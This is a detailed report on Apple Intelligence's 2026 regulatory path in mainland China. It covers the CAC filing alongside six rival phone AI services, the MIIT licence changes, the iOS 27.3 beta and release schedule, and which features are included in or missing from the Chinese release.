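| Filing number | Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 |
| Where it applies | Apple phones |
| Filing date | 8 July 2026 |

"ZhiNeng" in the filing number is the Chinese word for "intelligence" in Latin letters. A news digest on the Chinese portal Sina published the number that night, within hours of the notice, in *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026). The MIIT's record for the iPhone Duo has the same number, so the ministry was referring to this filing when it updated the phone's licence in October.

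The filing entity is fairly new. Deng reported in *Apple forms Shanghai data-processing venture* that Apple set it up with a registered capital of $35 million while its AI plans for China were still uncertain. The entity's stated business is software development, data processing, storage and big data services. Apple may have created it partly to run its AI service in China, but that description would also fit a lot of other work.

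The most important limit is in the entry on where the service applies. 李 (2026) pointed out in *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列* that the CAC tied each of the seven services to one brand of phone. Apple's filing covered only iPhones and only an on-device service, so a question that Siri passes to Alibaba's servers depends on Qwen's own filing.

### The other six services

All seven services have the same filing date, according to *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026), another article from the Sina digest. The English names below mostly follow KrASIA's *ModelBest's on-device AI model is coming to Samsung smartphones*. The companies are those MLex listed as providers.

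| Service | Company | Filing date | Known model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaoyi | Huawei | 8 July 2026 | No outside supplier known |
| AndesGPT | Oppo | 8 July 2026 | Oppo |
| BlueLM on-device model | Vivo | 8 July 2026 | Vivo |
| HyperAI | Xiaomi | 8 July 2026 | Probably Xiaomi (MiMo) |
| Galaxy AI | Samsung | 8 July 2026 | ModelBest (MiniCPM) |
| Doubao phone model | ZTE, which owns the Nubia brand | 8 July 2026 | ByteDance (Doubao) |

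The entry for Xiaomi is an inference. When reporters asked about the filing, Xiaomi talked about MiMo, its own family of models, and the MiMo-V2.5 series it had released in April. In the reply reported in 新京报's *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应* (2026), it did not say that HyperAI runs on MiMo. Oppo told the same newspaper that the filing was a "routine" compliance step and that the company would keep building on its Andes models.

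The Huawei, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia services all have the words for "large model" in their Chinese names. Apple, Samsung and Xiaomi each filed under a brand name that covers a whole set of features, so Apple's entry doesn't identify the model on the phone.

The shared date is further evidence that the CAC cleared the seven services as a group. Huawei is based in Shenzhen, Xiaomi in Beijing and Apple's subsidiary in Shanghai, so at least three provincial-level offices must have handled the applications.

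If the CAC held finished cases until all seven were ready, Apple may have satisfied the reviewers weeks or months before 8 July. Apple could then have spent some of the 387 days since the date in its filing number waiting for other companies. The others could equally have been waiting for Apple.

### Who was missing

The largest phone maker missing from the notice was Honor, a former Huawei brand and one of the biggest in China. The Sina digest was therefore wrong to claim that every mainstream brand now had its "ticket". Lenovo, which sells phones under the Motorola name, was also missing.

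On 14 July, the day before the notice, Honor announced a partnership with Alibaba on devices built around AI agents, according to Merits & Tree. The two companies planned to give details on 18 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and observers expected a new operating system for phones.

Honor might have been absent from the list because it applied late or failed a test. It might also have planned to send requests to a partner's servers, in which case the lighter registration could have been enough. Its absence did not mean that Honor had to switch off the AI features on phones it had already sold, since all the Chinese makers on the list had sold phones with AI features before they had this filing.

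### A separate list for phones

The CAC normally publishes new filings in two-month batches. It published the list for January and February 2026 on 17 March, according to Digital Policy Alert. The list for May and June came out in the first half of July, shortly before the phone notice. That list put the number of registered applications at 598, according to 网易数码's *国家网信办发布端侧生成式人工智能服务备案公告* (2026).

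The CAC announced the phone services seven days after their filing date of 8 July. Normally, they would have had to wait for the July and August list, which the CAC published on 14 September, 68 days after filing.

The CAC therefore chose to draw attention to these filings, though it gave no reason. It may have been thinking of the conference in Shanghai, which opened two days later with a speech by Xi Jinping. A list of both Chinese and foreign companies would have suited an event about international cooperation on AI. This is a guess, and a simpler explanation is that the CAC wanted phone makers to know that the new category existed.

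新京报 reported that Beijing had added one newly filed service that same day, the Doubao phone assistant. The Doubao model for Nubia phones was on the national list under ZTE's name. The CAC thus seems willing to treat an assistant and a model on the phone as two services, even when both carry the same brand.

### Apple and Samsung compared

Samsung was the only other foreign company on the list. Its entry had the same date as Apple's and was also limited to the company's own phones. But Samsung's customers in China had already been using AI features for nearly two and a half years. The Galaxy S24, launched there in January 2024, used Baidu's Ernie models for features such as translation and text summaries.

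| | Apple | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Filing date | 8 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| Scope | Apple phones | Samsung phones |
| First AI features for customers in China | Due in December 2026 | January 2024 |
| Model on the phone | Apple's own, trained with Alibaba's support | Probably ModelBest's MiniCPM |
| Other local partners | Alibaba (Qwen), Baidu (image search) | Baidu |

Samsung's early start shows that a foreign phone maker could offer generative AI in China, using a Chinese company's models, long before the CAC had a category for phones. This is close to the route that the CAC official called "simple and straightforward" in late 2024. Apple could perhaps have launched a smaller service the same way, with Siri and the writing tools passing requests to Qwen and no generative models running on the phone. But it would have had to give up on-device processing, the part of the design it advertises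 most.

The comparison suggests that Apple may be partly responsible for the wait. Nobody outside the company knows whether it asked for such a partial launch and the regulator refused, or it never asked. If it never asked, Apple's own product decisions caused at least part of the two-year delay.

Samsung again turned to a Chinese supplier, ModelBest, for the model on the phone. The start-up came out of a Tsinghua University laboratory in 2022 and raised more than 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million) in the first half of 2026, according to Merits & Tree. The CAC's entry does not name a supplier, but ModelBest's MiniCPM is probably at least part of what Samsung filed as Galaxy AI, since ModelBest announced the deal on the day of the notice.

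ModelBest also argues that the ability per parameter of the best open models doubles about every three and a half months. At that rate, a model released a year later would need only about a tenth as many parameters to do the same work. Even at half that rate, phone makers will want to replace the models they filed in July fairly soon. Providers must update their filings when a service changes, so the same seven companies may have to file with the CAC repeatedly.

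The industry analyst 丁少将 told 新京报 that the simultaneous filing of Chinese and foreign brands showed the regulator treated them alike. The notice supports this only for the final step, because it doesn't list when each company applied.

### What the notice left open

The CAC set no launch date. 网易数码 wrote the same afternoon that completing the filing did not mean the features were available to users, and that Apple still had to announce the date, the first features, the supported devices and the required system version. Apple would decide these, subject to any other permits it needed.

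Apple's entry names the service as a whole, so the CAC did not endorse particular features. ChannelNews nevertheless reported that the filing paved the way for writing assistance, image generation, notification summaries and custom emoji. That list reasonably describes Apple Intelligence abroad, but the first Chinese release has no Image Playground.

The filing didn't cover iPads or Macs. Alibaba's statement about Qwen that day, which The Standard carried, also covered the iPad, Mac and Vision Pro. A reader who saw only that statement could easily have thought the regulator had cleared all four product lines. The two texts are consistent because Alibaba was describing a plan for its own model and the CAC was recording a filing by Apple. The extension to tablets and laptops came in November.

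### Headlines and the market

Some headlines described the filing as permission to launch. Techlicious wrote that China had cleared Apple Intelligence "for launch on iPhones", and ChannelNews described Apple's tools as "cleared for China launch", although its article added that Apple had not confirmed a date. Caixin's phrase "paving way" was more careful. MLex's description of the filing as the removal of "a key regulatory hurdle" is the most accurate, because it allows that other hurdles may remain.

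The Sina digest quoted people familiar with the matter as saying that the filing was an important precondition and that Apple would not necessarily switch the features on at once, which proved correct. It also described the filing as the end of the compliance process, overlooking the phone licences, and predicted that the main features would arrive with the finished version of iOS 27. On 1 December, 139 days after the notice, Chinese iPhone owners were still waiting for the public release.

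Investors saw the notice mainly as good news for Alibaba, whose shares rose about 4%, according to The Next Web. Apple needed a sales boost in China less at the time, since its shipments there had grown 24.4% in the second quarter without Apple Intelligence.

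## From filing to release: phone licences, beta test and other devices

On 8 December 2026, 153 days after the filing date, Apple had still not released Apple Intelligence to the public in mainland China. That morning it sent out the release candidate of iOS 27.3, which becomes the finished version unless testers find a serious fault. 凤凰网's *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁* (2026) expected the finished version the following week (14 to 20 December).

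Two steps took up most of those five months. The industry ministry (MIIT) changed the iPhone's network access licences on 29 September, and Apple then had to test the software with developers.

### iOS 27 arrives without the features

Apple's annual software update was the obvious time to launch. In August, Reuters' sources expected the features "in the coming months", after an iOS update. PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market* took that update to be iOS 27 and expected the new iPhones that autumn to be the first with AI in China.

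iOS 27 came out on 15 September, 69 days after the filing date. According to 中华网's *苹果iOS 27正式版推送！iPhone 11也能升* (2026), the Chinese release notes did not mention Apple Intelligence at all, and the launch date was still unknown.

The phone licences are a simple explanation for the delay, since the ministry changed them two weeks later. But developers in China got their first test version only in November, so the features may not have been ready in September anyway. Apple could have held back the test version until it had the licences, in which case the ministry caused more of the delay than it seems from the dates.

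### What the phone licence covers

Under the Telecommunications Regulations, which the State Council issued in 2000, a phone that connects to the public network needs a network access licence from the MIIT. The maker applies with a test report from an accredited laboratory, and the ministry has 60 days to review the application. The tests mainly check whether the phone works properly with the network and meets national standards.

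Since 2013 the ministry has also required smartphone makers to declare the operating system and preinstalled apps. A generative model that comes with the operating system fits naturally into that declaration, which probably explains why the ministry records which chatbots a phone can use, even though it does not judge what they say.

The ministry published updated records on 14 October. They showed that the iPhone Duo (model A3721) had completed a "license renewal" on 29 September, China Daily reported. The new documents added the filing numbers of three AI models, one from Apple and two from Alibaba. Bloomberg reported that Apple received permits on the same day for recent iPhones in general, according to *Apple Intelligence reportedly coming to China in December, but without Siri AI* (2026).

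"Renewal" is misleading here. The iPhone Duo was due to go on sale in China the week after the records came out, so its licence can hardly have been about to expire. The ministry must have amended a licence that was only weeks or months old.

Nobody has published the date Apple asked for the change. If the 60-day limit applies to amendments and the ministry kept to it, Apple applied no earlier than 31 July, more than three weeks after the filing. Apple would then have spent some of the 83 days between the filing and the licences on its own preparation.

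### A second approval or an update of paperwork?

*Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* described the permits as additional clearance Apple needed before a consumer launch, but China Daily's account makes them sound more like an update to a register.

The evidence mostly favours the register. All three models had completed their filings with the CAC, Qwen in 2023. The ministry apparently changed the licences of several iPhones of different ages and hardware on the same day, which suggests that it handled them as a batch and did not examine how the AI behaved on each. The published records show no sign of a new test of the models' answers.

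Still, the ministry could have refused, and a company that depends on selling phones in China would be reckless to ship one that differs from its licence. So Apple needed a second permission, for the phone rather than the models. The only known examination of the models' output was the CAC's, so the July filing deserved the attention it got, even though it did not let Apple launch.

### The government's say over updates

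Bloomberg also reported that Apple had made concessions to get the service approved. The guardrails, which Apple developed with Alibaba, include a filter that lets the government approve ongoing updates to the AI models.

Bloomberg's description is hard to interpret because a filter blocks or passes text and doesn't approve new versions of a model. Bloomberg may have been describing two arrangements in one sentence, a content filter on the phone and a promise to clear model updates with the authorities.

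It is also unclear how much Apple conceded beyond what its rivals accept. Every provider must update its filing when its service changes, so Huawei and Xiaomi presumably can't replace their models freely either. Bloomberg compared Apple's arrangement in China with its arrangements in other countries, so the comparison doesn't show that Apple got worse terms than Chinese companies. The concession would be serious if officials must approve even small updates in advance.

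Prior approval of that kind would delay fixes as well as new features. If the model on the phone started giving dangerous medical advice, the safety standard would require Apple to fix the flaw promptly, but Apple might have to wait for an official's approval before releasing the corrected model.

### Tim Cook's date and the actual one

On 15 October, the day after the ministry published its records, Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman and former chief executive, said in an interview in Shanghai that Apple Intelligence had approval for the Chinese market and that a test version would follow later that month. TechNode's *Apple Intelligence to enter China beta testing this month, Tim Cook confirms* (2026) reports that he said the associated Qwen models were also approved. He named live translation, writing tools and photo clean-up among the first features and ruled out Siri AI.

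Apple had not released a test version by the end of October. iClarified reported on 30 October that testing would begin on 4 November and that the iPhone launch would follow in December. Apple had announced this schedule on the Chinese version of its news site, according to MacRumors.

The first beta of iOS 27.3 came out in the early hours of 4 November in China, when it was still 3 November in the United States, so reports give both dates. This was 20 days after Cook's interview and four days after the end of the month he had promised. The short delay did not change the December target, which Bloomberg had reported the day before the interview.

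MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026) reported that developers in China could turn the features on after installing the beta. Apple lets anyone with a free developer account install such betas, so an iPhone owner willing to use unfinished software could have had Apple Intelligence from that day. This was the first time Apple had deliberately offered it in mainland China, seven months after the accidental release in March.

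A third beta followed on 1 December, two weeks after the second, according to 新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026). The release candidate came a week later, 34 days after testing began.

### Tablets and laptops

The July filing covered only iPhones. On 9 November the Shanghai office of the CAC announced that Apple Intelligence had also completed the filing for use on Apple tablets and laptops. 凤凰网科技 reported that the same Shanghai subsidiary had made the filing.

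The extension came 124 days after the iPhone's filing date. Apple may have applied for it before the phone service passed. If it applied afterwards, the review took less than a third of the 387 days between the date in Apple's filing number and the phone filing. A shorter review would make sense, because the regulator had already tested the service and mainly had to consider new hardware.

The announcement's wording is narrower than some coverage suggested. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence clears China regulatory hurdle for iPads and Macs* (2026) refers to Macs in its headline, though its text correctly says Mac laptops. Read literally, the announcement leaves Apple without a filing for desktop computers such as the Mac mini and iMac, even though they run the same macOS as a MacBook. It also leaves out the Vision Pro headset, which is neither a laptop nor a tablet. The Shanghai office may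 have used "laptops" loosely, or Apple may have to extend the filing again.

It is also unclear when iPads and MacBooks will get the features. At the end of October, Apple promised support on other platforms after the necessary approvals. On 2 December, more than three weeks after the Shanghai notice, MacDailyNews wrote that the iPad, Mac and Vision Pro were still waiting for separate regulatory approvals.

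It may simply have repeated Apple's older statement, or Apple may need something more, at least for some devices. An iPad with a mobile connection uses the public network as a phone does, so its licence presumably needs the same change as the iPhone's. A Wi-Fi iPad does not connect to the mobile network, so the filing could be the last major step for that model.

Apple is testing iPadOS 27.3 alongside the iPhone software and released the third beta of both on the same day, according to 凤凰网's *苹果iOS/iPadOS 27.3开发者预览版Beta 3发布* (2026). The December update could therefore lack Apple Intelligence on iPads in China.

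### What the first release includes

The Chinese version contains most of what Apple launched abroad in 2024 and 2025. 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026), which describes the November beta, has the fullest list. Live translation works in messages, phone calls and FaceTime, and with certain AirPods it also works for in-person conversations. Users can search their photos with an ordinary sentence and get summaries of recorded calls and voice notes. They can also type to Siri, which Apple says now follows a conversation better.

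Both the phone and Siri must be set to simplified Chinese or English, so an owner who uses traditional characters has to switch. MacDailyNews adds that iPhones sold in mainland China (model numbers ending in CH/A) keep the whole Chinese version, including its content filter, when their owners travel.

The most important missing feature is Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant of June 2026. Qureshi (2026), in *Apple Intelligence Is Finally Coming to China in iOS 27.3*, attributes its absence to local regulatory hurdles, because the assistant relies on Google's models. This is plausible, since Apple would need to replace or file anything derived from Google's technology, but Apple has not given a public reason.

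Siri AI is unavailable in the European Union as well as in China. Apple said in October that it was working with the EU authorities to find "a path forward". In countries where Apple does offer the assistant, users had to join a waiting list in September. The gap between Chinese and foreign iPhones is therefore somewhat smaller in practice than it appears from the feature lists.

There is little evidence for the common assumption that regulation kept Image Playground and the newer Genmoji out of the Chinese release. Bloomberg reported that the launch would leave out Apple's in-house image-generation tools, but didn't link this to a particular rule. A ban on image generation can't be the reason, because the Chinese release includes the older Genmoji and lets users create pictures through Alibaba's "Qwen Creation". Apple's own image model might have failed a test or might not be part of the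 filed service. Apple might also have decided that adapting it for China wasn't worth the effort when Alibaba already had a filed image model.

Bloomberg also wrote that text generation would be limited in some apps, but did not name the apps. MacDailyNews lists composing new text among the included functions. Both can be right if users can only generate new text through Qwen, and Qwen is not available in every app where the other writing tools work.

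| Feature | First Chinese release | Reason that sources give |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading, rewriting and summarising text | Included | – |
| Live translation | Included | – |
| Photo clean-up, photo search, memory films | Included | – |
| Mail and notification summaries, smart replies | Included | – |
| Summaries of calls and voice notes | Included | – |
| Visual intelligence | Included, with Qwen and Baidu | – |
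| Typing to Siri | Included | – |
| Generating new text | Limited in some apps | None |
| Genmoji | Older version only | None |
| Image Playground | Missing | None specific to it |
| Siri AI | Missing | Regulation, according to Qureshi |
| Separate Siri app | Missing | None |
| Other features announced in June 2026 | Missing | None |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers | Chinese servers instead | Compliance with local rules, according to MacDailyNews |

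Bloomberg doubted that the package would help Apple much, because its features are fairly basic and two years old, and Chinese rivals already have their own. That seems right for customers who choose a phone for its AI. But existing iPhone owners get the features free with an update, and they may find live translation or call summaries useful even if Huawei phones have had something similar for years.

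### Counting from the filing

The table counts from the filing date of 8 July and uses Chinese dates.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since filing |
|---|---|---|
| CAC publishes the filing | 15 July | 7 |
| iOS 27 released without Apple Intelligence | 15 September | 69 |
| MIIT changes the iPhone licences | 29 September | 83 |
| MIIT's records become public | 14 October | 98 |
| Cook promises a beta in October | 15 October | 99 |
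| First developer beta of iOS 27.3 | 4 November | 119 |
| Filing extended to tablets and laptops | 9 November | 124 |
| Release candidate of iOS 27.3 | 8 December | 153 |
| Public release, expected | 14–20 December | 159–165 |

A release in the expected week would come 917 to 923 days after Apple announced the features in June 2024.

The licences account for at most 83 of the days since the filing. Another 36 passed before the first beta and 34 more before the release candidate. No known permit for iPhones was outstanding during those last 70 days, so Apple's own testing and release schedule probably explains most of them. The main reason for doubt is the arrangement for approving model updates. If officials had to clear each change Apple made during testing, some of that time was also regulatory review.
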